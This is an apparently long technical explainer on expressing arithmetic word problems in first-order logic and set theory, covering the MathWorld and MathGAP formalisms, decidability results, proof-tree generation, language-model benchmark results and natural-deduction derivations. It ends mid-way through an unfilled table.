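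With 25 schools, we know how many additions the proof needs. In Will's toy problem, the number of shares is the unknown, so no fixed number of additions is enough. The proof needs a general theorem, from outside the meaning axioms, that n separate sets of size q have n × q members in total.

**Comparison.** As Opedal and colleagues print it, the axiom for additive comparisons is

∀e ∀vₛ ∀vₜ ∀mₛ ∀mₜ ∀r (ComparisonAdd(e) ∧ Arg(e, r) ∧ Source(e, vₛ) ∧ Target(e, vₜ) ∧ Measure(vₛ, mₛ) ∧ Measure(vₜ, mₜ) → mₛ + r = mₜ)

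The last equation adds a set to a number. In the balloon problem it becomes 101 + r = 232, where r is a collection of balloons. The later MathGAP paper by Opedal and colleagues repeats the axiom with the same slip, and the next line of its proof puts a number where the set r had been. The authors clearly mean the size of r, so the repair is to introduce that size as mᵣ:

∀e ∀vₛ ∀vₜ ∀r ∀mₛ ∀mₜ ∀mᵣ (ComparisonAdd(e) ∧ Arg(e, r) ∧ Source(e, vₛ) ∧ Target(e, vₜ) ∧ Measure(vₛ, mₛ) ∧ Measure(vₜ, mₜ) ∧ Measure(r, mᵣ) → mₛ + mᵣ = mₜ)

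The balloon formula supplies every condition before the axiom's arrow, with mₛ = 101, mₜ = 232 and mᵣ = u₁. The axiom then gives 101 + u₁ = 232, so u₁ = 131.

A person might overlook the slip, but many proof checkers reject "101 + r" at once because r has the wrong type. A system without types might accept the formula but then fail to derive the answer, because nothing connects the set r to the number u₁ in that equation.

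Opedal and colleagues define multiplicative comparisons "similarly", and the same repair gives mₛ × mᵣ = mₜ. The set r fits less well here because, if Alice has twice as many apples as Bob, the formula contains a set of 2 apples, although the 2 in "twice" does not count apples. "Half as many" is worse, because no set has half a member. The translator can avoid the fraction by reversing the arrow, since "Bob has half as many as Alice" and "Alice has twice as many as Bob" describe the same situation.

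The paper also has axioms for containers that a story leaves out. For example, a story may include "Alice ate 3 apples" without giving the number she had. One of these axioms implies that a transfer of apples has a source, which is a set of apples with some owner and some size. Each kind of object, such as apples or balloons, needs its own version of this axiom because first-order logic can quantify over objects but not over predicates such as Apple.

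### "At least" and "exactly"

Suppose a language model reads the balloon problem and writes that James has 5 balloons. We would expect a checker to find a contradiction with "James has 232 balloons", but there is none. Each formula only asserts that a certain set exists:

∃v (Owner(v, James) ∧ Measure(v, 232) ∧ ∀x∈v Balloon(x))

∃w (Owner(w, James) ∧ Measure(w, 5) ∧ ∀x∈w Balloon(x))

Neither formula requires the set to contain all of James's balloons. If James has 232 balloons, we can take any 5 of them as w, and both formulas are true. The translation treats "has 5" much like "has at least 5". English sometimes does too, as when someone with 20 dollars truthfully answers yes to "Do you have 5 dollars?" In a story problem, though, "has 232" means exactly 232.

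The equations in the first solver example avoided this problem because b was the number of apples Bob has, and one number cannot be both 2 and 5. To get the same effect with sets, we need an axiom that an owner has only one set of a given kind at a given time.

The obvious way to express "a given kind" is to require that all the members of both sets are balloons. The same wording fails for Gavin. His blue shirts are all shirts, and so are all 23 of his shirts, so the axiom would make the two sets identical and imply that 6 = 23. The kind has to come from the container's label in the graph, not from its members. We can add a predicate Kind(v, k), where k combines the entity, attribute and unit, so that "shirt" and "blue shirt" are different kinds. The uniqueness axiom is then

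∀v ∀w ∀o ∀k (Owner(v, o) ∧ Owner(w, o) ∧ Kind(v, k) ∧ Kind(w, k) ∧ Time(v) = Time(w) → v = w)

In graph terms, two containers with the same structure and time are the same container. If two such containers, v and w, have 232 and 5 members, the axiom makes them one set with two cardinalities, which is impossible. The axiom correctly leaves "James has 5 red balloons" compatible with the story.

The conversion procedure assigns times only through arrows, so two separate sentences about James's balloons have no times in common, and the axiom does not apply to them. The translator has to add a condition such as Time(v) = 0 to both. A different problem arises if the graph describes the carrot sticks that James eats before dinner and those he eats after dinner simply as James's carrot sticks, with one time for the parts and the whole. The axiom then implies that 22 = 15. The translator can avoid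 this by adding an attribute such as "eaten before dinner".

### One set at two times

In the conversion, Time is a property of the set itself, which causes problems when someone's possessions stay the same while other things change. For example, Bob has 5 apples, Alice has 3 more than Bob, and Alice eats 2 of hers. The question is how many more apples than Bob she has now.

The graph is easy to solve. Alice starts with 8 apples and is left with 6, which is 1 more than Bob has. But the graph has only one container for Bob, because nothing happens to his apples. The original comparison gives that container the same time as Alice's 8 apples, and the question gives it the same time as her 6. The transfer puts those two times one step apart, so the formula implies t = t + 1. A solver can derive any answer from this contradiction.

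One repair is to give Bob a second container for the later moment and add an axiom that amounts stay the same unless an event changes them. The axiom is needed because a description of what an action changes does not by itself imply that everything else stays the same. Researchers who study formal accounts of action call this the frame problem.

The empty set causes a related contradiction. Suppose Alice has 3 apples, eats them all, buys 2 more and eats those. She has no apples at two different moments, but there is only one empty set, and it cannot have two times. If we have added the axiom that a container has only one owner, then "Alice has no apples and Bob has no apples" is also a contradiction, because the empty set would have two owners. The cleanest solution is to treat a container as an object separate from the set of things in it. Two empty containers can then have different owners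 and times.

### When the toys do not divide evenly

If Will had spent 45 dollars on the game instead of 47, he would have 38 dollars left for the 4-dollar toys. The program that solves MathWorld graphs would divide 38 by 4 and return 9.5 toys.

The formula has no solution. The rate axiom requires dividing the 38 dollars into shares of exactly 4 dollars, one for each toy, but nine shares total 36 dollars and ten total 40. The premises are therefore inconsistent, so an entailment test would pass every step of every solution, including "Will can buy 900 toys".

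Most people would answer that Will can buy nine toys and keep 2 dollars. The rate axiom excludes this answer because it assumes that he spends all his money, while the question is only how many toys he could buy. A better translation divides the 38 dollars into money for toys and change. If n is the number of toys and c is the change, then

4 × n + c = 38, with 0 ≤ c < 4

The only solution with a whole number for n is n = 9 and c = 2. First-order logic can express this easily, but a MathWorld graph cannot, since it has no inequalities. Other stories require rounding up. If 38 children travel in vans that seat four, they need ten vans, and two seats stay empty.

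The result of an automatic test also depends on whether the solver uses real numbers or whole numbers. For the equation 4 × n = 38, Z3 returns "sat" if n can be any real number and "unsat" if n has to be a whole number. Viktor Kuncak's *Quantifier-Free Boolean Algebra with Presburger Arithmetic is NP-Complete* treats the general case. A set of conditions with no solution in real numbers has none in whole numbers either, but a set with no solution in whole numbers may still have one in real numbers. A solver that uses real numbers can therefore miss a contradiction, but any contradiction it finds also holds for whole numbers.

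Real numbers suit some containers. Kuncak describes the two properties a real-valued size needs. The sizes of separate sets add up, and a set contains a subset of every smaller size. Coffee has both properties, since ten grams of coffee contain 4.7 grams, but balloons lack the second because a set of ten balloons has no subset of size 4.7. Will's problem involves both kinds of container, since dollar amounts can be fractions but toy counts must be whole numbers.

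### Which logic this is

Opedal and colleagues present their conversion as a proof that first-order logic can express everything in MathWorld. This is true if the logic comes with a background theory of sets and arithmetic. The conversion relies on symbols such as ∈, ∪ and + having their usual meanings, but pure first-order logic doesn't fix those meanings, just as it doesn't fix the meaning of the predicate for "more than". The variables for containers range over sets, but the formulas are still first-order because sets can be objects in the domain.

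MathWorld uses only a small part of this language. Opedal and colleagues compare it with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Unlike that notation, MathWorld cannot express "not", but it can state that every member of a container is a balloon, while Abstract Meaning Representation has no direct way to express "every". The paper also states that MathWorld does not allow sets of sets, though a footnote makes an exception for rates, whose axiom relies on them.

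### Which parts a program can always decide

A language is decidable if some program can determine, in finite time, whether any given formula in it is true. Pure first-order logic and set theory as a whole are undecidable, but much of what story problems need belongs to a decidable language called Boolean algebra with Presburger arithmetic. It has sets, which we can unite, intersect and compare, whole numbers, which we can add and compare, and the size of each set as a number. Kuncak and Rinard (2004) proved this language decidable in *The First-Order Theory of Sets with Cardinality Constraints is Decidable*, disproving a published conjecture. They wanted to verify computer programs, for example to show that a counter always matches the number of items in a list.

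Their method replaces sets with numbers. Gavin's shirts show how it works.

1. Draw overlapping circles for three sets: all his shirts, the blue ones and the green ones. The circles divide the domain into 8 regions, counting the region outside all of them.
2. Introduce an unknown number for the size of each region.
3. Translate the statements about sets into statements about these numbers. No shirt is both blue and green, which empties 2 regions. The blue and green shirts together are exactly Gavin's shirts, which empties 3 more.
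4. Apart from the outside, only two regions remain, with sizes b and g. The problem then reduces to b = 6 and b + g = 23.

The last step involves only whole numbers and addition, and mathematicians have long known how to decide such statements. Kuncak and Rinard also show how to remove quantifiers over sets by turning a statement about an unknown set into a statement about numbers. For example, there is a set that contains exactly k members of a given set and leaves out exactly l if and only if the given set has k + l members.

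The number of regions doubles with every additional set, so 20 sets produce more than a million. Kuncak later showed that if a formula without quantifiers has a solution, it has one in which all but a few of these regions are empty. For conditions on the sizes of 20 sets and of the domain, his basic bound allows fewer than 270 non-empty regions. The problem is therefore NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one may take a long time in the worst case.

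Transfers, part-whole relations and additive comparisons fit into this language, as long as the quantities in the story are counts. For a given graph, we can replace each "there is" with a new name and apply the axioms to the graph's arrows, so no quantifiers remain. For example, "Every member of v₁ is a balloon" becomes "v₁ is a subset of the balloons". The equations contain only addition.

Rates are harder to express. In Kuncak and Rinard's language, members of sets have no inner structure, so a set cannot contain groups of students. When the story states the rate, we do not need such a set, because the language allows multiplication by a fixed number. For the Lansing problem, "the number of students is 247 times the number of schools" is enough.

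If the rate, the source and the target are all unknown, the equation multiplies two unknown numbers. No program can decide, for every system of such equations, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. This is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of deciding this for polynomial equations. *On the Complexity of Convex and Reverse Convex Prequadratic Constraints* (Raya, Hamza and Kunčak, 2023) explains that squares alone are enough to cause the difficulty. Products can be written using squares and sums, since 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b².

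*On Classical Decidable Logics extended with Percentage Quantifiers and Arithmetics* (2021) states that the problem remains undecidable even if every equation has the form u = 1, u = v + w or u = v × w. MathWorld can represent these forms as a container with one thing in it, a whole with two parts, and a rate with an unknown quantity, respectively. If a graph may use the same unknown in several places, MathWorld can therefore express every system of such equations, and no program can determine for every graph whether it has a solution in whole numbers. None of these papers contains this conclusion about story problems, and it has little bearing on ordinary ones, where most of the numbers are in the text. It also does not apply if the amounts can be any real number, because Alfred Tarski found a method for deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers.

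Multiplication causes more trouble than sets of sets. *The decision problem for a three-sorted fragment of set theory* (2015) lists several decidable languages with separate variables for individuals, sets of individuals and sets at higher levels. In *Cartesian Products in Boolean Set Theory*, Cantone and Ursino (2026) settled an open question by proving that a basic language of sets remains decidable when it includes the set of all ordered pairs from two sets. These languages describe which things belong to which sets but include no arithmetic on the sizes of those sets. Adding that arithmetic would bring multiplication back, because 25 schools and 247 seat numbers form 25 × 247 pairs.

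Some solvers work with sets directly. The solver cvc5 supports finite sets with union, intersection, membership and cardinality, according to its *Theory Reference*. A checker could give cvc5 transfers and part-whole relations as statements about sets, and a known rate as multiplication by a fixed number.

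## Arithmetic inference rules and proof trees

Proofs in full first-order logic are far longer than the solutions people write for story problems. MathGAP keeps its proofs short by applying arithmetic rules directly to logical forms such as cont(Alice, 3, apple), so a proof has about as many steps as an ordinary worked solution.

Opedal and colleagues released MathGAP in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It generates new problems for testing language models. Many public test problems are probably in the models' training data, and few need long proofs. MathGAP builds a proof first and then writes a story to match it, so the experimenter can make the proof as long as necessary and no model can have memorized the answer.

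### Logical forms and rules

MathGAP leaves out MathWorld's rates and adds a new form, comp-eq, which equates two differences. It has five logical forms in all.

| Logical form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cont(a, q, e) | a has q of e |
| comp(b, a, q, e) | b has q more of e than a |
| transfer(b, a, q, e) | b receives q of e from a |
| partwhole(a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ, q, e) | a₁ to aₙ have q of e together |
| comp-eq(b, a, d, c, e) | b has as many more of e than a as d has more than c |

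Units and attributes are optional, as in MathWorld. The rules combine these forms as follows.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | cont(a, q₁, e) and comp(b, a, q₂, e) | cont(b, q₁ + q₂, e) | Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more than she does, so Bob has 5. |
| Transfer | cont(a, q₁, e) and transfer(a, b, q₂, e) | cont(a, q₁ + q₂, e) | Alice has 3 apples and Bob gives her 2, so she now has 5. |
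| Difference | cont(a, q₁, e) and cont(b, q₂, e) | comp(b, a, q₂ − q₁, e) | Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 5, so Bob has 2 more than Alice. |
| Part-whole | cont(a₁, q₁, e₁), …, cont(aₙ, qₙ, eₙ) | partwhole(a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ, q₁ + … + qₙ, e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₙ) | Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 5 bananas, so together they have 8 fruits. |
| Comp-eq | cont(a, q₁, e), comp(d, c, q₂, e) and comp-eq(b, a, d, c, e) | cont(b, q₁ + q₂, e) | Alice has 7 apples. David has 2 more than Charlie, and Bob's lead over Alice is the same as David's over Charlie. So Bob has 9. |

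The list is not exhaustive. In one of the paper's examples, Lucy has 27 apples, 11 more than John, so John has 27 − 11 = 16. This step uses the comparison rule in reverse, with subtraction instead of addition. The transfer rule has a similar variant for the person who gives the apples away.

The part-whole rule does not require that the parts don't overlap, although the set formulas do. Omitting this condition is safe as long as the parts belong to different people and no apple has more than one owner. The comp-eq rule is the least natural of the five. Its sentences are awkward in English, and the word "difference" does not always make clear who has more.

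### Why order matters only for transfers

Comparisons, differences and totals describe a single moment, so their premises support the same conclusion in any order. For example, swapping the premises of the difference rule gives "Alice has −2 more apples than Bob", which is equivalent to "Bob has 2 more apples than Alice".

A transfer changes an amount, so the result depends on whether the story gives the amount before or after the transfer. Alice ends with 3 apples if she has 5 and then eats 2, but with 5 if she eats 2 and then has 5. MathGAP's logical forms have no arrows or numbered times, so only their order in the list shows the order of events. A checker that ignored this order would accept that Alice ends with 3 apples in both stories.

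### A proof tree and its measures

Suppose Alice has 5 apples, Bob has 3 more than Alice, Charlie has 10, and David has 2 more than Charlie. The question is how many more apples David has than Bob. The proof tree for this problem has the answer at the top, and the premises of each conclusion branch off below it:

```
comp(David, Bob, 4, apple)
├── cont(Bob, 8, apple)
│   ├── cont(Alice, 5, apple)
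│   └── comp(Bob, Alice, 3, apple)
└── cont(David, 12, apple)
    ├── cont(Charlie, 10, apple)
    └── comp(David, Charlie, 2, apple)
```

The four leaves, which have nothing below them, are the facts given in the problem. By the comparison rule, Bob has 5 + 3 = 8 apples and David has 10 + 2 = 12. By the difference rule, David then has 12 − 8 = 4 more apples than Bob.

Opedal and colleagues measure the complexity of such a tree in several ways. Its depth is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the answer to a problem fact, which is 2 here. Its width is the number of leaves, which is 4 here. MathGAP turns each leaf into one sentence, so the width is also the number of sentences before the question.

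A tree is linear if every step uses at most one premise that is not a problem fact. The tree above is nonlinear because its final step needs two derived amounts, Bob's 8 apples and David's 12. An example of a linear problem is to find how many apples David has if Alice has 5, Bob has 3 more than Alice, and David has 4 more than Bob. The first step uses two problem facts to get Bob's 5 + 3 = 8 apples, and the second adds the stated 4 to get David's 8 + 4 = 12. This tree has depth 2 and width 3.

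In linear problems made only of comparisons or transfers, the proof tree's width is always one more than its depth. In part-whole problems, a single step can add any number of amounts, so the difference can be larger. If ten people pool their fruit, the tree has depth 1 and width 10.

### Generating a problem from its proof

The program that writes the problems starts from the answer and works backward.

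1. Choose a logical form at random as the root.
2. Pick a rule whose conclusion matches the root, and add the rule's premises as branches.
3. Do the same for the new leaves until the tree reaches the required depth or width.
4. Use templates to turn the leaves into sentences, from left to right, and the root into a question.
5. Go through the tree in post-order, which means that every node comes after its premises, and write a sentence for each node.

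The last step produces a reference chain of thought. For the tree above it reads:

> Alice has 5 apples. Bob has 3 more apples than Alice. So Bob has 5 + 3 = 8 apples. Charlie has 10 apples. David has 2 more apples than Charlie. So David has 10 + 2 = 12 apples. So David has 12 − 8 = 4 more apples than Bob.

This method avoids translating English into logical forms, the riskiest step between text and proof, because it starts with the logical forms and generates the English from them. Opedal and colleagues decided against having a language model rephrase the sentences for variety, partly because the new wording might no longer match the logical forms. As a result, the stories are monotonous. A typical one lists people who each have some number of computers more or fewer than the person before.

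### Deep nonlinear trees

With only containers and comparisons, the program cannot make the tree about Alice and David much more complex. To expand a leaf, it has to find premises that imply it. The leaf comp(Bob, Alice, 3, apple) could follow only from Alice's count and Bob's count, but both are already in the tree, and Bob's count depends on this comparison.

The program can still expand the containers. For example, Alice's 5 apples could follow from the facts that Emma has 1 and Alice has 4 more than Emma. But each such expansion adds another comparison that cannot be expanded, so the proof tree consists of two linear chains that meet only at the root.

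The comp-eq rule solves this problem. Bob's 8 apples can now follow from three premises:

- cont(Alice, 5, apple)
- comp(Emma, Frank, 3, apple)
- comp-eq(Bob, Alice, Emma, Frank, apple)

Emma and Frank are new to the story, so their comparison can follow from two new containers, and the program can expand each of those in turn. (The paper prints this step with a difference of 4 but still gives Bob 8 apples, although 5 + 4 is 9. A proof checker would reject it.)

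To build a nonlinear tree of depth D, the program starts with either a container or a comparison. It expands comparisons with the difference rule and containers with the comp-eq rule, except just above the bottom level, where containers get the simpler comparison rule. The comp-eq facts themselves remain leaves. The width of the finished tree is

W(D) = 2ᴰ + f(0) + f(1) + … + f(D − 2)

Here f(d) is the number of containers at level d, with the root at level 0. Without the comp-eq facts, every conclusion has two premises, so the bottom level has 2ᴰ leaves. The other terms count the comp-eq facts, one for each container that the comp-eq rule expands.

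The values of f follow from the rules. Expanding a container produces one container and one comparison, while expanding a comparison produces two containers. Each comparison below the root comes from a container one level up. For d of 2 or more, this gives

f(d) = f(d − 1) + 2 × f(d − 2)

| Root | f(0), f(1), …, f(5) | Width at depth 3 | Width at depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 1, 1, 3, 5, 11, 21 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 128 + 42 = 170 |
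| Comparison | 0, 2, 2, 6, 10, 22 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 128 + 42 = 170 |

Each additional level roughly doubles the length of the story. A problem of depth 7 has 170 sentences before the question, and its proof has 127 rule applications.

### Results for the models of 2024

Opedal and colleagues tested five models that are now well out of date: Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Every test set contained 400 problems of the same type and complexity. Most of the experiments compared four kinds of prompt:

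- the problem alone, known as a zero-shot prompt;
- the problem after worked examples that each take one step;
- the problem after worked examples of varying complexity, all simpler than the problem itself;
- the problem after worked examples of the same complexity.

Each prompt included 12 worked examples with their reference chains of thought, or 5 for nonlinear problems, whose texts are much longer.

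Accuracy on linear problems tended to fall as depth increased from 6 to 10. The exception was the larger Llama 3 model (70 billion parameters), which solved nearly all of these problems.

**Width.** Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the models generally did worse on part-whole problems than on linear problems with the same number of sentences. Even the larger Llama model had trouble. Opedal and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because a part-whole problem needs only one proof step. But in a problem with 11 people, that step contains ten additions, which the depth of the tree does not reflect.

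**Nonlinear proofs.** On nonlinear problems, the accuracy of all five models fell toward zero between depth 3 and depth 6. Length alone does not explain this, because the models usually did considerably worse on nonlinear problems of depth 3 than on linear comparison problems of depth 9, although both have ten sentences. Two possible reasons are that the models had to return to earlier results instead of using each one immediately, and that comp-eq sentences are rare in ordinary text. Opedal and colleagues found errors of both kinds in the models' answers. Because only the nonlinear problems contained comp-eq sentences, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tree's shape from that of the unfamiliar wording.

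Opedal and colleagues took linear comparison problems of depth 5 and moved one sentence to the front of the story. This does not affect the proof, since order matters only for transfers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. The models did best when the sentence came from near the beginning or end of the story and worse when it came from the middle, though the researchers had expected accuracy to fall steadily with the distance moved. Many of the mistakes occurred at the step that needed the moved sentence, and faulty logic seemed to be more common than faulty arithmetic.

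Worked examples did not consistently help. Examples of varying complexity usually worked better than one-step examples, but in many cases the models did about as well with no examples.

### Output limits and shuffled stories

Opedal and colleagues also tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Both did better on nonlinear problems than the other five models. Their scores depended heavily on the output limit, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write.

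| Model | Nonlinear problems | Output limit in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 400 of depth 7 | 4,096 | 0.25% |
| o1-preview | 400 of depth 7 | 10,000 | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 400 of depth 6 | 10,000 | 77.5% |
| o1-preview | 100 of depth 7, shuffled | 25,000 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 of depth 7, shuffled | 25,000 | 11% |

o1-preview solved one of the 400 depth-7 problems with the lower limit and 306 with the higher one, so a lack of space accounts for about three quarters of its failures in the first test. A depth-6 problem and its reference solution total about 2,500 tokens. At depth 7 they would need about twice as many, so a limit of 4,096 tokens leaves little room for anything beyond a bare solution.

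For the last two rows of the table, Opedal and colleagues put the 170 sentences of each story in random order. The proof is the same, but the model has to search the whole story for the premises of each step. This was much harder for both models, although the output limit may again have caused some of the failures, since the paper reports results for only one limit. The gap between 5% and 11% is too small to show that DeepSeek-R1 was better, because each model attempted only 100 problems.

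### Scoring by the last number

Every MathGAP problem comes with a complete proof, but Opedal and colleagues scored only the models' final answers, not their reasoning. Their program compared the last number in each response with the correct answer. They also read some of the responses to see what kinds of mistakes occurred.

In the problem about Alice and David, a model might add wrongly and write that Bob has 9 apples and David has 13. The difference is still 4, so the response counts as correct. The method can also reject a good solution that ends with "David has 4 more apples than Bob, who has 8", because it takes the last number, 8, as the answer.

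This scoring method is still in use. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents a technique in which a language model writes its reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. For the models that reasoned in ordinary text, the experimenters again took the last number as the answer, including on a set of automatically generated story problems.

Scores of this kind are weak evidence about how a model reasons. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the perspective of mathematics education, concludes that language models are excellent at solving story problems but, like many students, seem to solve them without making sense of them. We would expect high accuracy if this view were correct, so high accuracy does not count against it.

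### Later results

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, extended MathGAP with nine new kinds of statement. The order matters for six of them, such as "A and B switch the apples they have". A swap is hard to track because it changes two amounts at once, and earlier results about either person may no longer hold.

They tested each model on 20 problems per setting, with five attempts at each problem. The scores are pass@5, which usually counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts is correct. On trees up to depth 9 with the new statements, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 55%, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 35%, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without its extended reasoning) scored 15%. These figures are rough, since with 20 problems a score of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 75%.

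Malek and colleagues also added people and sentences that had nothing to do with the answer. With one irrelevant person and no irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% and GPT-4o 58%. With six irrelevant people and 60 irrelevant sentences, their scores fell to 35% and 0%.

Malek and colleagues attribute some of the failures to small errors that accumulate over many steps. The MathGAP results for o1-preview illustrate how strong this effect can be. It solved 76.5% of problems with 127 steps, but only 5% when the problems were shuffled. If each step is equally likely to be right, errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, these scores correspond to getting about 99.8% and 97.7% of steps right. An increase from 2 to 23 errors per 1,000 steps would therefore be enough to turn success on most problems into failure on nearly all of them. Real models can notice and correct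 their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

Other tasks show a similar decline. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find a path between two points in a network. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini found 96% and 99% of the paths in an older test, where identifying the right next step takes very little searching. Their accuracy dropped abruptly on new networks that required far more searching.

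In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used MathGAP to train and test small open models. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in the required format. For linear problems, the training proofs had only one to five steps, while the test proofs had up to 18. The table shows accuracy before and after training on the problems in random order.

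| Model | 5 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 39% → 90% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 75% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 66% → 80% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 98% → 98% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

The larger Llama model improved greatly on proofs more than twice as long as any in its training set. It improved similarly on wider proofs. Its accuracy on part-whole problems with 16 to 19 people rose from 10% to 87% after training on problems with at most 10 people.

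Mordig and colleagues mainly tested whether training on easy problems before hard ones helps, and they found no consistent benefit. The models lost accuracy on longer proofs, which they suggest would not have happened if the models had learned the underlying rules. But the decline could also come from small errors accumulating, since even a model that has learned every rule may sometimes misapply one. The rewards depended on the answer and its format, so training did not discourage wrong steps that happened to lead to the right number.

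No MathGAP scores appear to exist for the leading models of 2026. The 5% and 11% on shuffled stories came from o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), so they are not estimates of what current models can do. Opedal and colleagues called MathGAP "future-proof" because it could generate problems that were too hard for the best models of the time. It can generate longer problems, but whether those would be too hard for today's models is unknown.

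## Breaking an arithmetic rule into natural-deduction steps

MathGAP uses a comparison rule to infer "Bob has 5 apples" from "Alice has 3 apples" and "Bob has 2 more apples than Alice" in one step. This is not a rule of first-order logic, but an appendix to the MathGAP paper derives it in 23 lines from the basic rules of natural deduction and a few meaning axioms.

A strict proof checker would reject the derivation as printed, mainly because the formula for the second premise does not mention Bob. The paper does not discuss or correct this fault. It does not affect MathGAP's experiments, because the problems and answers come from the one-step rules.

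### The basic rules

Gentzen wanted a formalism "as close as possible to actual reasoning" (as translated in Pfenning's *Natural Deduction*, 2004, the lecture notes that the MathGAP paper cites). Each logical word has an introduction rule for proving a formula that contains the word and an elimination rule for drawing conclusions from such a formula.

| Rule | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
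| ∧-introduction | from A and B, derive A ∧ B | Alice has 3 apples. Bob has 5. So Alice has 3 and Bob has 5. |
| ∧-elimination | from A ∧ B, derive A or derive B | Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 5. So Bob has 5. |
| →-introduction | if B follows from the temporary assumption A, derive A → B | Bob has 2 more apples than Alice. Suppose she has 10. Then he has 12. So if she has 10, he has 12. |
| →-elimination | from A → B and A, derive B | If Alice has 10 apples, Bob has 12. Alice has 10. So Bob has 12. |
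| ∨-introduction | from A, derive A ∨ B or B ∨ A | The apple is red. So it is red or green. |
| ∨-elimination | from A ∨ B, derive C if C follows from A and also from B | Bob has 5 or 6 apples. Either way he has more than 4. So he has more than 4. |
| ¬-introduction | if the assumption A leads to a contradiction, derive ¬A | Suppose Bob has 4 apples. That contradicts his having 5. So he does not have 4. |
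| ¬-elimination | from A and ¬A, derive anything | Bob has 5 apples, and he does not. So Alice has 900. |
| ∀-introduction | from P(c), derive ∀x P(x), if the proof assumes nothing about c | Whatever c is, if c is red, then c is red or green. So everything red is red or green. |
| ∀-elimination | from ∀x P(x), derive P(a) for any name a | Everyone has an apple. So Alice has an apple. |
| ∃-introduction | from P(a), derive ∃x P(x) | Alice has an apple. So someone has an apple. |
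| ∃-elimination | from ∃x P(x), derive C if C follows from P(c), where c is a new name | Someone has 3 apples. Call that person c. Then c has an odd number of apples. So someone has an odd number of apples. |
| =-introduction | derive a = a | 5 = 5 |
| =-elimination | from a = b and P(a), derive P(b) | n = 5, and Bob has n apples. So Bob has 5 apples. |

Classical logic, the usual kind, also has a rule that derives A from ¬¬A, but the comparison rule does not need it.

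The introduction and elimination rules for a connective have to match. According to Pfenning's notes, an elimination rule is too strong if it yields more than the introduction rule required. For example, if we could derive A from A ∨ B, we could start with "Alice has 3 apples", introduce "Bob has 900 apples or Alice has 3 apples", and then derive "Bob has 900 apples". We could prove any statement this way, so ∨-elimination has to consider both cases.

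Several rules use a temporary assumption, which holds only within a part of the proof called a subproof. The example below, adapted from LibreTexts' *The Existential Elimination Rule*, is about a bowl of apples in which every apple is red or green and some apple is not red. The vertical bars mark the subproof.

```
1   ∀x (Red(x) ∨ Green(x))     premise
2   ∃x ¬Red(x)                 premise
3   | ¬Red(d)                  assumption (d is new)
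4   | Red(d) ∨ Green(d)        ∀-elimination, 1
5   | Green(d)                 ∨-elimination, 3 and 4
6   | ∃x Green(x)              ∃-introduction, 5
7   ∃x Green(x)                ∃-elimination, 2 and 3–6
```

Line 5 covers two cases. If d is green, there is nothing left to prove. If d is red, that contradicts line 3, and by ¬-elimination anything follows, including that d is green. So d is green in both cases.

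### Why the witness needs a new name

The name d in this proof is a witness, which means it stands for some apple that makes line 2 true, although we do not know which one. Kansas State University's *Rules with ∃* uses "Jane" in the same way. If all we know is that someone is human, we can call that person Jane and prove that Jane is mortal. It follows that someone is mortal, whatever the person's real name is.

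This works only if the proof uses no other assumptions about Jane. The witness's name must therefore not occur in any other assumption used in the subproof, in the "there is" formula, or in the conclusion carried out of the subproof, and each restriction blocks a different invalid argument.

The name introduced for an existential claim must not already appear in another assumption. Milne Publishing's *Reasoning with quantifiers* illustrates this with two true premises: there is a President of the United States, and there is a Pope. If we call both of them p, we can prove that someone is both President and Pope. In the same way, using one name for "someone has exactly 3 apples" and "someone has exactly 5 apples" would let us prove that one person has both exactly 3 and exactly 5.

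Suppose someone has more apples than Alice. If we named that person Alice, it would follow that Alice has more apples than herself.

Suppose someone has 900 apples, and call that person c within a subproof. The subproof's conclusion cannot mention c. If "c has 900 apples" could leave the subproof, no assumption about c would remain, and we could use ∀-introduction to conclude that everyone has 900 apples.

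∀-elimination can use any name, including one already given to a witness, because a "for all" formula is true of everything. Proofs therefore usually introduce names for witnesses first and then apply ∀-elimination to those names. The only requirement is to replace every occurrence of the variable with the same name. From "anyone who has 3 apples has an odd number of apples" we can derive "if Alice has 3 apples, Alice has an odd number of apples", but not "if Alice has 3 apples, Bob has an odd number of apples".

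### The comparison rule in 23 lines

The MathGAP derivation works for any two owners, any two numbers and any kind of thing. In the version below, Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more than Alice. Apples(v) is short for ∀x∈v Apple(x), and n is the number of apples Bob has. The paper does not mark subproofs; after each "there is" formula, it states the formula for the witness and continues.

Lines 1 and 2 unpack the first premise, "Alice has 3 apples", and give her set of apples the name v₁.

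| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
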